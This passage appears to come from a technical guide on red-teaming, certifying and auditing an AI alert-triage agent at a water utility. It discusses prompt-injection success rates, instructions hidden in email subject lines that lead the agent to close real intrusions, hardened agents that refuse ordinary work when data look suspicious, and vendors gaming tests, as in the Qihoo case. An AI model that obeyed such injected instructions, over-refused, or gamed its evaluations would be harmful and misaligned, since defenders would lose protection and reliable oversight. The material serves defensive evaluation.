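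A short test with no successful attacks proves little. By the sample-size formula, 300 attempts without a success are still consistent with a success rate of about 1%, and at that rate an attacker with 1,000 tries would almost certainly succeed. Testers would need about 58,400 failed attempts in a row to show that such an attacker has less than a 5% chance of success. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks like the ones they tried.

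However, real attempts are not independent, as Anthropic's results for 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios show. The third column gives the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt would succeed if every attempt had the same chance of success.

| Model | Success per attempt | Expected scenarios broken | Actually broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 40 | 31 |
| Fable 5.1 with data inspection | 2.05% | 39 | 18 |
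| Opus 5 with data inspection | 0.39% | 22 | 11 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 18 | 7 |

Successes cluster in scenarios where the model has a weakness, so the formula understates the danger in those scenarios and overstates it in the others. VentureBeat gives a similar example from tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one success would be nearly certain within 25 attempts, but the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. In a coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. The utility should ask for results by scenario and look at the worst first.

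Attackers also become more likely to succeed as they learn. In the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Against several models, successes came faster after a few thousand attempts, possibly because someone had found a method that worked and reused it.

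The defender partly controls the number of attempts. If each failed attempt raises an alert and staff block the sender after 20, a 0.5% success rate per attempt gives the attacker about a 9.5% chance of succeeding instead of 99.3%. An outsider also rarely learns whether the agent closed an alert, which makes the attack harder to improve. But an attacker can get around these obstacles by changing addresses or rehearsing on a purchased copy of the agent, so the red team should test the blocking as well as the agent.

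### Human and automated testers

Nasr and colleagues found that, on a selected set of defended systems, their automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. The humans had an advantage, because more than 500 of them took part against one search method. The comparison also dates from 2025, and automated attacks built on current models would probably do better. Gray Swan's *Latest News* summarises a December 2025 study with Stanford University in which purpose-built AI agents outperformed most human professionals at breaking into a real organisation's network, at a fraction of the cost. Breaking into a network is a different skill from misleading an agent, and Gray Swan has a commercial interest in automated testing, but the result makes it hard to argue that people are always better.

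A less obvious weakness of automated testers is that they repeat themselves. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports an experiment with two attack programs on the same small model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. Researchers then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with attacks that neither had seen. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other in 11. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups.

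The researchers think the programs had found a few tricks and kept rewording them. When a vendor reports that its agent survived thousands of attacks, the utility should therefore ask how many different techniques those attacks used. The many versions of each attack script in the sandbox present the same problem.

People are better able to use local knowledge. A tester who has worked in the SOC knows that analysts expect a contractor's login at two in the morning, and can disguise an intrusion as one. But testers' skill varies widely. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few participants disproportionately influenced the results. They also identified five families of attack that worked across several scenarios and models with little change, and four of the five each came from a single person. Four testers chosen for their availability might not include anyone that skilled.

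It is sensible to use both. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists such a mixture for the company's new model: human and automated attackers inside the company, outside testers, and a public bug bounty, which pays people for each flaw they find. The utility can't run a competition, but it can ask whether its supplier has entered one. The audit should check whether the outside testers are independent enough.

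### Testing after release

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, stresses that security tests have to keep changing because attackers adapt to particular targets and defences. The utility could adopt this routine:

| Occasion | What testers do |
|---|---|
| Any change to the model, instructions, tools or log sources | Rerun every known attack five times |
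| Every month | Add attacks from new research, from competitions and from the utility's own logs |
| Every three months | Let people who have not seen the agent's earlier results attack it afresh |
| After a repair | Rerun the original attack, try new ones aimed at the repair, and repeat the ordinary triage cases |

The five reruns are necessary because an attack that worked once may fail the next time against the same model. If it works half the time, the chance of missing it is 50% with one rerun and about 3% with five. Testing has to continue on schedule even when nothing changes at the utility, since someone may publish a new technique for attacking the model it already uses. The certificate's terms determine how these tests fit with its renewal.

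Testers should keep some attacks secret from the developers. Suppose they have 100 attacks, show the developers 60 and hold back 40. After a repair, all 60 fail against the agent, but 6 of the 40 succeed. The repair has then blocked the examples the developers saw without removing the weakness. Once the developers have seen those six attacks, the testers have to replace them with new secret ones.

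Competition organisers also withhold attacks. Zou and colleagues planned a private leaderboard so that developers could not tune their models to the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 successful attacks, all of which had worked against an open model but not against any closed model. They sent the other attacks to the developers concerned and the two government institutes. Withholding attacks from the public also makes misuse less likely.

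A list can also be unfair to the models that were attacked to create it. Attackers in a competition tailor their texts to those models, which therefore tend to do worse on the list than models that weren't in the competition. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that the participants did not target. The utility should take the same care when it compares a new agent with the old one, because most of the attacks on its list were developed against the old one.

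A repair can also do harm. Zorz notes that some hardened agents learn to stop work whenever the data look suspicious, which defeats the attack but leaves the task unfinished. At the utility, an intruder could then plant suspicious text to make the agent give up, and the intrusion would go uninvestigated. The retest should therefore include the ordinary triage cases and count a refusal as a failure.

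The researchers in Zorz's report tried to avoid both problems. They rewarded their attack program for finding new techniques and trained the agent to check that each action served the user's request before taking it. Ready-made attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, and one hardened model completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. Attackers who revised their texts over about 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 hardest tasks.

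### When testers find nothing

When a red team finds nothing, the system may be strong, or the team may have lacked the skill or time to break it. Nasr and colleagues write that testing can never prove a defence sound, and that evaluators can at most try as hard as possible to break it and fail. Because the strength of this evidence depends on the testers' effort, the red-team report should list their experience, hours, access and techniques, and describe any attempts that nearly succeeded.

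The utility can check the testers by giving them two versions of the agent, one with its defences switched off, without telling them which is which. Nasr and colleagues ran a human competition in which participants faced each challenge both with and without the defence. If the utility's testers can't break the unprotected version either, their failure to break the protected one is almost no evidence about the defences. If they break the unprotected version within an hour but fail to break the other in three weeks, the defences have made a difference against those testers and methods.

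Some of the most useful tests assume that an attacker has already fooled the agent, so they do not depend on the testers' inventiveness. The utility can let testers issue commands from the agent's own account. They repeat the earlier check on the rule that protects the pump computers, then try to exceed the hourly limit on laptops and to change the rules. If the rules hold, even a prompt injection that nobody has thought of yet will not let an attacker do any of these things.

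No such rule can stop the agent from wrongly closing an alert, so testers can use the agent's account to close the alerts for 20 staged attacks, then record how many the routine rechecks find and how many days that takes. If the rechecks find 12 within a week and never find the other 8, the utility knows roughly how often they would miss an attack hidden by a successful injection and how long they would take to find the rest, even if the red team never managed to write such an injection.

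## Issuing a certificate and keeping it current

By now the utility has sandbox scores, a pilot record and a red-team report, all for particular versions of its agent. The certificate summarizes this evidence in a page or two. Managers and insurers will often read only the certificate, and may assume that anything it leaves out is not a problem.

### What the certificate names

Tsegai and colleagues and Shah found that the same model can behave very differently in another agent design or with more authority. The certificate therefore has to identify the model version, instructions, tools and permissions together, not just the product name. For a file such as the instructions, the assessor can record a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters even one character.

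The EU's certification scheme for digital products offers a template for what to publish with a certificate. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) requires a public report with each certificate. The report lists the version of every component, the settings the testers used, and the assumptions about how and where customers will run the product. It also describes any threats the product does not counter that a buyer might need to know about.

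A certificate for the utility's agent could look like this, with invented results:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | Alert agent, release 4.2, as installed in the utility's SOC |
| Model | One dated version of the supplier's model, with its settings |
| Instructions | File of 14 November 2026, identified by its hash |
| Tools and data | Log search, close, escalate, isolate; firewall, login, email and laptop logs |
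| Permissions | Closes office-network alerts and isolates 20 spare laptops without approval; a separate rule blocks isolation of 40 plant computers |
| Conditions of use | At most 12,000 alerts a week; analysts recheck a sample of closures; plant-network alerts and unfamiliar kinds of alert go to a person |
| Tests passed | 473 attacks, 1 closed; 1,000 harmless alerts, 31 escalated; 2,995 harmless alerts, no isolation; 120 commands to isolate plant computers, none carried out |
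| Known failures | With instructions hidden in email subject lines, testers got the agent to close 2 of 50 staged intrusions, so analysts read every email alert it closes |
| Not tested | Intrusions that arrive through a supplier's software update |
| Dates | Issued 1 December 2026; expires 28 February 2027, or earlier after a change that requires a retest |

The certificate gives counts because a percentage would make the system look more reliable than the evidence supports. One miss in 473 is an observed miss rate of 0.2%, but the test supports only the claim that the true rate is below 1%. The entry on known failures describes the kind of attack and what the utility does about it. The exact wording of the attack stays in the confidential evidence so that an intruder cannot copy it.

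The expiry date matches the red team's schedule of a new attack every three months. It does not guarantee that the agent will withstand attacks until then. The CCRA Management Committee's *Certificate Validity* (2021) makes this point about Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of digital products. The default five-year validity is administrative and governs matters such as how long a product stays on the public list, not how long it can resist attackers.

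### Certificates for companies, people and testing firms

Suppliers often hold certificates for something other than the agent. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. An auditor checks, for example, whether the company assesses risks, assigns responsibility and reviews its systems after changes. A company could do all this carefully and still sell an agent that misses 10% of attacks, because the standard sets no limit on misses. If one certified company had built all six agent designs in the study by Tsegai and colleagues, it would have held the same certificate whether it sold the best or the worst of them.

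Personal certificates certify a person's knowledge. Those described in SAIG's *Recertification* last 24 months, and holders renew them through further education and a short scenario update or practical check. A certified analyst may supervise an agent better, but passing the exam does not change the agent's own error rate.

Some schemes approve testing firms. CREST (2022), which accredits security companies, runs one with the UK's Civil Aviation Authority to give airlines and airports some assurance when they choose an auditor. This kind of certificate matters to the utility because a good testing firm makes a test result more believable. But a supplier that advertises an approved tester has shown only who did the testing, and the utility still has to ask what the tester found.

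### AIUC-1

AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), comes closest to what the utility needs. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says the assessment starts with choosing which agents to cover, usually those with the most autonomy or the most sensitive data. AIUC's team then looks for gaps and helps to close them, and the whole process typically takes four to eight weeks. According to Sensiba, an audit firm, an accredited auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and the agent is then tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the same combination of auditing and adversarial testing, with BSI, a standards and certification company, auditing the operational controls.

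An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if new tests are run at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, which supplies a certified customer-service agent. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* also lists outside evaluations at least every three months among the controls. The standard changes quarterly, so the utility should ask which edition a supplier passed.

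AIUC-1 covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. These categories are general enough to apply to a customer-service agent as well as a security agent. An agent could resist every attempt to extract private data and still dismiss one intrusion in ten, so the utility has to check separately whether anyone measured the miss rate. The experiment in Zorz's report also suggested that the number of prompts matters less than the number of different techniques.

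### Common Criteria

Under Common Criteria, a laboratory evaluates a product against its security target, a document that lists the security functions the product is supposed to have. The applicant may write this document itself, so a supplier could obtain a certificate that covers the functions protecting the agent's settings and passwords but not how many attacks the agent misses. The certificate would be accurate, but a hurried buyer could easily think it covered attack detection too.

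The EU's version of the scheme has applied since February 2025. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) rules out self-assessment and normally limits a certificate to five years. The holder must ensure that every product it sells under the certificate is "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory evaluated.

To keep the certificate after the product changes, the holder writes an impact analysis that covers each change, the evidence it affects and its likely effect on security. The certification body then decides whether the change is minor or major. If it is minor, the certificate remains valid and the body adds a maintenance report. If it is major, the laboratory evaluates the product again, reusing earlier results that still apply.

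The December 2025 amendment defines a minor change as one that "does not adversely impact" the assurance that the certificate expresses, and a major change as one that "may" do so. A change with uncertain effects therefore counts as major. Several minor changes can together count as a major one. A bug fix can also be major, because its effects are hard to predict. A change that closes an exploitable hole is major too, which could discourage holders from repairing their products, so the scheme lets a holder whose certificate covers a patching procedure install a patch for a critical vulnerability while the laboratory is still evaluating it. The holder must submit the patch within five working days.

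An unchanged product can also become less secure as attackers improve. The CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), the international rules on changed products, states that maintenance gives no assurance against attack methods discovered since the original certificate. That assurance requires a re-evaluation or a re-assessment, in which the laboratory repeats its search for vulnerabilities on the same product. Certification bodies have since moved to a newer edition; Sweden's, for example, follows version 3.1 of February 2024, according to CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025). The EU rules keep re-assessment as a separate procedure.

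### Threat-led penetration testing

Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), authorities select banks and other large financial companies in the EU for threat-led penetration testing (TLPT), in which a red team imitates the attackers most likely to target each company. Article 26 of the act, the European Union's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires these tests on live systems at least every three years, though the authority may ask for more or fewer.

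The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). The attack lasts at least 12 weeks and follows at least three scenarios. The defenders, including the SOC, do not know about it, because knowing would make them more alert than usual. If the testers get stuck, a small group of insiders can give them the information or access they need to test the next step. Afterwards both sides replay the attack together, and the company writes a plan to fix what the testers found.

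If a bank's SOC uses an AI agent, the test exposes the agent to realistic attacks alongside the analysts who supervise it, which few other tests do. But the attestation that the authority issues at the end confirms only that the test followed the rules. Its required contents include the dates, the functions in scope, whether the bank used its own staff as testers, and the length of the attack, but not how far the testers got. A bank whose agent closed every alert about the attack could receive the same attestation as one whose agent caught the testers on the first day. The utility would learn far more from the summary of findings, if a bank agreed to share it.

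| | AIUC-1 | Common Criteria in the EU | Threat-led testing under DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it tests | A company's chosen agents | A product, against a list of security functions | A financial company's live systems and defenders |
| How often | At least every three months | Before the certificate, then after major changes or on request | At least every three years, unless the authority changes this |
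| After a change | The next periodic test, at most three months later; buyers should ask whether a release triggers one sooner | Maintenance report or new evaluation | No automatic new test |
| Main gap for the utility | May not measure missed attacks | Supplier may leave missed attacks out of the list | Attestation omits the outcome |

### When releases outnumber tests

Suppose a supplier releases a new version every month and an assessor tests the current version once a quarter. Two in three releases then go live without a test. This rises to 12 in 13 if releases are weekly, and to 35 in 36 if releases are monthly and tests happen every three years. If an assessment takes eight weeks, a supplier with monthly releases may have replaced the tested version twice before the certificate arrives.

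The utility can close most of this gap because some of its tests are much faster than others. The three main gates are automated and use 4,468 recorded cases. At five minutes a case, ten copies of the agent would finish them in about a day and a half. A red team needs three weeks and a pilot needs five, which is too long to repeat every month. It therefore makes sense to run the automated tests on every release and keep the quarterly date for the tests that need people.

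The more often a utility tests new releases, the more likely it is that at least one result will be wrong. An agent that misses exactly 1% of attacks has about a 5% chance of passing the gate of 473 attacks. If all 12 releases in a year were that bad, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. A good agent, with a true miss rate of 0.1%, fails about 8% of the time, so if all 12 releases were that good, the chance that at least one would fail is about 64%. The utility has to decide in advance what to do when a release fails. If the supplier still offers the previous version, keeping it running until the next release is safer than retesting the new one until it passes.

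### Which changes trigger a retest

The utility can adapt the division between minor and major changes, adding an intermediate level for tests that cost little. The levels below are the utility's own choices.

| Change | Retest |
|---|---|
| Corrected spelling on the analysts' screen | None; the team records the change |
| Reworded instructions, a new log source, or a new tool that can only read | Partial: all automated gates and all known attacks |
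| A different underlying model, or memory carried from one alert to the next | Full: automated gates, a fresh red-team attack and a new shadow run |
| Permission for a new action, such as isolating servers | Full for that action, including containment tests on the copy of the network |
| A newly published attack technique, with no change to the agent | Red-team tests with that technique |
| A change at the utility, such as a new office network | Partial, plus a short shadow run on the new alerts |

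A partial retest covers all the automated cases because nobody can reliably predict which ones new instructions will affect. The supplier should describe each change, but the assessor should choose the level of retesting, since the supplier saves time and money whenever a change counts as minor. After five partial retests in a row, the utility requires a full one, including a new red-team attack, because a series of small changes could turn the agent into a different system.

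The old version keeps working while the new one runs in shadow. This is harder when the new release fixes a serious weakness, because each week of testing leaves the weakness open. The EU's rule for critical patches suggests a compromise. The utility could install the fix immediately, require the agent to get approval before every closure and isolation, and restore the agent's authority to act without approval once the new version passes testing. Analysts would have much more to read for a few days, so the utility should plan for extra staff.

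### Hosted models

Many agents send their data to a model that runs on computers belonging to the supplier or to another company the supplier relies on. Whoever runs the model can replace it without changing anything at the utility, and can also alter a safety filter or add hidden instructions while keeping the model's name the same. The certificate would then describe a system that no longer exists, and the utility might not know. Such a supplier could not honestly promise that its product is strictly identical to the one the laboratory evaluated.

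The utility can best prevent this through its contract with the supplier. The contract can require the supplier to use one dated version of the model, announce any change 60 days ahead and keep the old version available until the retest ends. The utility needs at least 60 days because the new shadow run alone takes five weeks. If the supplier buys the model from another company, it needs the same promises from that company. A utility can also run a model on its own machines, as the university in the study by Banstola and colleagues did. It then controls the model file, but has to maintain the hardware and may have to accept a weaker model.

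The utility should also check whether the supplier keeps its promise. It can record the model version that the service reports with each answer, but this won't reveal a change made under the same version name. A daily test can reveal more. Suppose the utility tests the agent every morning on 100 recorded attacks that are typical of those it handles. If a hidden change raises the agent's miss rate to 5%, there is a 99% chance that it will miss at least one attack that morning. At a miss rate of 1%, the chance is 63%. An unchanged agent with a miss rate of 0.1% would also miss at least one on about one morning in ten, so a single miss should be investigated before anyone suspends the certificate.

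An agent's behavior can change considerably before it misjudges an attack, so a team that checks only verdicts may notice the change late. The team can also compare which logs the agent searches and how many steps it takes. Both vary from run to run even with fixed settings, so the team needs several weeks of normal morning runs as a baseline.

### Suspension and withdrawal

If nobody could suspend a certificate, people would keep trusting it after the evidence behind it had failed. In the EU scheme, a holder whose product no longer conforms has at most 30 days to propose a remedy. The certification body can suspend the certificate if it receives no suitable proposal, or immediately in an emergency. A suspension lasts up to 42 days, and the national authority can extend it to a year in total. The holder must tell its customers and publish the reasons, except for details that would help an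 attacker. If the problem remains, the certification body can withdraw the certificate.

These periods suit a payment terminal better than an agent that makes thousands of decisions a week. At the limits set by its gates, the utility's agent closes about 9,400 alerts a week, or more than 56,000 in 42 days. The utility therefore ties the agent's authority to its certificate. If the certificate is suspended, the agent loses its power to close alerts or isolate laptops that same day and goes back to making recommendations.

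Any of these events suspends the certificate:

- The model, instructions, tools or permissions no longer match the certificate.
- A scheduled test is more than a week late.
- Someone demonstrates an attack that makes the agent close a real intrusion, and the utility has no other way to catch it.
- The independent record of the agent's actions has a gap that nobody can explain.

The utility lifts the suspension after a retest that covers the cause. If the supplier has no remedy within 30 days, or has concealed a change, the assessor withdraws the certificate. A new one requires a full retest.

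### What the law requires in late 2026

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for digital products on the EU market. It entered into force on 10 December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, as well as severe incidents. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

The act requires stricter checks for two classes of products it calls important. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) describes them. Class I includes antivirus software and SIEM systems, which collect and analyse security logs. Manufacturers may assess their own Class I products if they fully apply recognised European standards. Class II includes firewalls and systems that detect or prevent intrusions. Class II products need an outside assessment or a suitable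 European certificate.

A product's core function decides its class. Software that automates responses can often collect and analyse logs too, but under the regulation this generally does not make it a SIEM system. The utility's agent, which works on alerts from other products, might therefore face only the ordinary rules, under which a manufacturer assesses its own product. If the supplier sold it as a system that monitors traffic and actively responds to intrusions, it could fall into class II. The agent's authority to isolate machines does not determine its class. In either case, the regulation mainly covers the product's own security and sets no maximum miss rate.

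The EU AI Act (2024) treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of water. Recital 55, part of the act's explanatory introduction, adds that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components, so the utility's agent would probably be exempt from the high-risk duties. If the utility also used the agent to watch chlorine readings for equipment faults, the exemption might not apply.

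These high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would delay them for uses such as water supply until 2 December 2027 at the latest. SAIG reports that a political agreement on the package was reached on 7 May 2026. The agreement has no legal force until the EU formally adopts and publishes it, so the utility's lawyers should take the final date from the EU's Official Journal.

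No official scheme appears to certify AI security agents specifically yet. The EU's Common Criteria scheme recommends sets of requirements for passports, payment terminals, tachographs and similar devices, but none for AI agents. A supplier could still apply for certification using its own security target. The law behind the scheme may also change, since a proposal from January, accompanied by the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026), would replace that law.

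The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance to help organisations set priorities for AI and cybersecurity. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft from December 2025, covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI in cyber defence, and protection against attacks that use AI. A supplier can say that it follows the profile, but NIST does not certify products against it.

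## Auditing the certificate

The utility's managers now have a certificate full of test results that they did not see anyone produce. No official scheme stands behind it, so they hire an outside auditor to check that the evidence exists, is sound and supports what the certificate states. The auditor works in this order:

1. Confirm that the utility runs the version that the assessor tested.
2. Trace each statement in the certificate to its evidence.
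3. Check that the record includes every test run.
4. Rerun a sample of the tests.
5. Inspect the failures and repairs.
6. Compare the test results with live incidents since then.

The version comes first because the other steps are pointless if the results belong to a different system.

### The version tested and the version in use

On 30 April 2015 three antivirus test laboratories, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin, revoked all the certifications and rankings they had given the Chinese company Qihoo 360 that year. Qihoo's product contained four detection engines. The laboratories found that every copy Qihoo submitted had another company's engine, Bitdefender's, switched on and Qihoo's own switched off, according to a statement quoted in Graham Cluley's *Revealed*. Consumers received a version that used Qihoo's own engine, according to South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties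 with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*. The laboratories said this gave users a "considerably lower level of protection" and probably more false alarms, according to The Register's *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (2015).

Qihoo denied sending the laboratories a different version. But the laboratories wrote that Qihoo eventually confirmed the difference in engine settings after several requests, according to a passage of their statement that SweX (2015) reposted on a user forum. Both accounts could be true if the program was the same and only its settings differed. Qihoo also argued that all Chinese antivirus firms adjust their software for Western laboratories because people in the West use the internet differently, according to Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences*. CIO's *Tencent, Qihoo antimalware firms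 are accused of cheating* reports that Tencent lost its rankings too.

Settings can greatly affect a product's test results. AV-TEST's *Qihoo 360* lists two results from October 2017 for version 9.2 of the product. It scored 1 out of 6 for protection with the default engine, but scored 4 and earned a certificate with engines from Avira and Bitdefender.

The utility's auditor therefore takes the agent's settings from the utility's own installation, never from a copy provided by the supplier. The auditor hashes the instructions, tools, permissions and blocking rules and compares the results with the hashes in the certificate. A hosted model is harder to check because the utility has no file to hash. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests statistical signatures for this purpose. One way to make a signature is to ask the model a few hundred fixed questions many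 times during certification and record how often each answer occurs. If the live service later gives very different proportions, the model or its settings have probably changed. A small change could still go unnoticed.

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include security vendors and test laboratories, has rules against what it calls a golden sample, a product version that is made to do well in tests and never given to ordinary users. AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) requires vendors that formally take part in a test to disclose any unusual difference between the tested product and the one they sell. They must also disclose features that treat test cases differently because of file or folder names that testers are known to use.

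Much of this depends on voluntary disclosure by vendors. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) shows that the test complied with the current edition of the standard even though only two of the eight vendors, Avast and Avira, had accepted the status that requires such disclosures. This is not evidence against the other six, but it means that a laboratory has to obtain copies of the products the way a customer would, and the standard requires it to publish how it did so.

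### Tracing each statement to its evidence

Engineers in safety-critical industries often set out their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They divide the main claim into smaller ones until each rests on a record that someone can open and check. The main claim here is that the agent can safely close office-network alerts and isolate 20 spare laptops without approval. In this invented audit, the argument looks like this:

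| Claim the argument needs | Evidence on file | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misses under 1% of attacks | 473 test attacks, 1 closed | Full results, with a log of each run |
| The test attacks resemble those the utility faces | A list of the incidents behind them | No incident from another water company |
| Analysts read every email alert that the agent closes | A written instruction to analysts | Analysts opened only 610 of the 700 such alerts in December |
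| The agent handles at most 12,000 alerts a week | Weekly counts | 13,400 in the week before Christmas |
| The 20 laptops are spare | An equipment list from October | The payroll office now uses one of them |

Every test result in the certificate is correct, but four of the five claims have a gap. The most serious gap is that the email alerts go unread. The assessor had accepted the agent's vulnerability to instructions hidden in subject lines only because analysts were supposed to read those alerts.

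One weakness of a structured argument is that its author chooses the claims. If nobody thought to claim that the log sources keep working over a holiday, no empty cell in the table shows the omission. The auditor can look for missing claims by starting from past incidents. Wu did this for software that checked AI-written reports, labelling 24 earlier incidents by whether the checker could have detected them. Sixteen had left no trace in the checker's input. The utility's auditor can take each recent intrusion and look for a record in the file that would have revealed it.

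The auditor may want a language model's help to read thousands of pages. Wu's checker used one but required it to quote its evidence word for word. Software discarded any quotation that did not appear in the original, and a finding with no quotations left did not count. This requirement was justified because the model had reported a text as cut off when the checker itself had shortened it. It keeps out invented evidence but does not catch problems the model overlooks.

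### Checking that nobody removed a run

A complete set of results is hard to reconstruct afterwards, so the testers have to keep these records from the start:

| Record | How to keep it | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan | An outsider receives it before testing begins | Criteria that changed after the results came in |
| Log of every run | Numbered, time-stamped and signed entries | Deleted or altered results |
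| Configuration fingerprint | A hash of the settings with each run | Results from another version |
| Held-back cases | The assessor stores them where the supplier cannot read them | An agent tuned to the known tests |
| Human decisions | The name, time and reason for each verdict, exclusion or approval | Failures that someone relabelled as passes |

To protect the log, the test software includes in each entry a hash of the previous one, so anyone who alters an old entry has to alter all the later ones. The software also signs each entry with a secret key that neither the agent nor the supplier can use, and every evening it sends the latest hash to an outside time-stamping service. A supplier who rewrote last month's results could not make them match the hashes already time-stamped.

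These measures protect an entry only after the software has written it. A signature would have preserved the invented failures in Wu's results file. Comparing records from separate sources is therefore worthwhile. Yang and colleagues counted a planted file as having run only if the agent's command history and an outside file monitor both showed it.

A signed log also won't show a run that nobody logged, so the auditor needs a record outside the testers' control, such as the model supplier's bills. The utility's three main gates use 4,468 cases. If the bills show about 13,400 investigations, the testers probably ran the whole set three times. If they kept only the best attempt, an agent that misses 1% of attacks had a 14% chance of passing the attack gate, instead of 5%. The extra runs may have an innocent explanation, such as crashed test software, but then the log should include the crashes.

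AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) covers products that protect AI agents. The utility's agent does security work itself, but the advice on evidence applies to it equally well. The June draft tells testers to keep the original prompts, tool records and logs long enough for others to verify the results. AMTSO adopted a final version on 2 September, according to its *Documents*.

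### Rerunning a sample

Suppose the evidence includes 1,200 results, mostly containment tests and adjudicators' verdicts, and each takes a person about an hour to repeat and regrade. Checking all of them would take one person 30 weeks. The auditor checks 60 chosen at random, which takes a week and a half.

If 5% of the results are wrong, there are 60 wrong ones and 1,140 right ones. The chance that the first pick is right is 1,140/1,200, the chance that the second is also right is 1,139/1,199, and so on for 60 picks:

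chance of finding at least one wrong result = 1 − (1,140/1,200 × 1,139/1,199 × … × 1,081/1,141) ≈ 95.7%

The simpler formula 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ gives nearly the same answer, 95.4%. The sample is much worse at finding rarer errors.

| Wrong results among 1,200 | Chance that a sample of 60 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (5%) | 95.7% | 57 |
| 12 (1%) | 46% | 264 |
| 1 | 5% | 1,140 |

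A sample of 60 can therefore reveal widespread carelessness, but it is unlikely to catch a single error that decides the outcome. The agent closed one attack in 473, the most the first gate allows, so wrongly recording one more closure as a pass would have turned a fail into a pass. The auditor can rerun all the automated gate cases and sample only the work that needs people.

The supplier must hand over all the records, or at least deposit their hashes, before the auditor announces the sample. Otherwise someone could alter the 60 chosen results before the auditor sees them. The auditor can also check suspicious results, such as those a tester corrected late at night, but should count them separately because they are not a random sample.

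If one of the 60 is wrong, up to about 90 of the 1,200 could be wrong at the usual 95% confidence. The auditor then has to find out why, because a typing error affects one result, while a grading rule that counts timeouts as passes affects every timeout.

### Reruns when answers vary

A language model's answers vary between runs, so a changed answer does not prove that anyone falsified the record. The test may also have changed. AMTSO's draft gives the example of an attack that stops working because a server it depends on has gone offline. It advises testers to check that each attack works both before and after a series of runs. It also advises them to define what they reset between runs, such as the agent's memory, and to report the spread of results instead of a single pass or fail.

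The auditor can then compare totals. The certificate records 1 closed attack in 473, and in the rerun the agent closes 3. If nothing has changed, each of these four misses was equally likely to occur in either run. The chance that at least three of the four fall in the rerun is 5/16, or 31%, so the difference is not a sign of dishonesty. If the agent closed 7 attacks in the rerun, the chance that at least seven of the eight misses fall there would be 3.5%, and the auditor should look for a hidden model change or a discarded set of results.

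Even an honest record can make an agent look better than it is. An agent with a true miss rate of 1% would miss three or fewer of 473 attacks about 30% of the time, so the rerun alone is weak evidence that the rate is lower. The auditor should report both totals and ask for a test with new cases, because repeating the old ones until the total improves would bring back the problem of unlimited attempts.

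Individual cases sometimes give clearer evidence. Suppose the log shows that the agent escalated an attack, but the agent closes it in all ten reruns. Even if the agent normally escalated that attack half the time, ten closures in a row would happen in only about one of every 1,000 sets of ten reruns. Either the record is wrong or something about the agent or the test has changed.

### Failures, repairs and live incidents

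The auditor reads the whole history of each failure. If the hash of the agent's instructions changed the day after a miss, someone probably repaired the agent, and earlier results no longer count towards the gate.

Testers can also record failures under other categories. AMTSO's draft allows them to record a result as inconclusive if, for example, the equipment failed or the evidence conflicts. This is reasonable, but if the testers attempted 493 attacks, called 20 inconclusive and replaced them, the auditor has to look at all 20.

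Corrections to the ground truth need the same attention. AV-Comparatives' *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test* reports that vendors disputed 38 samples in one test and that the laboratory accepted 25 of the disputes, with no effect on the awards. At the utility, one accepted dispute could turn a failed gate into a pass. The auditor should check who requested each correction and whether anyone looked equally hard for errors that had favoured the agent.

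The last comparison is between the certified miss rate and real attacks. In the eight weeks since the assessor issued the certificate, the utility has had about 800 attacks. At the certified rate of 1%, the agent would have missed eight on average, and 15 or more only about 2% of the time. If analysts already know of 15 misses, the certified rate is probably too low for current conditions, especially since they recheck only some of the closed alerts. Knowing of only three misses would be weaker evidence in the agent's favour, because there may be others they haven't found.

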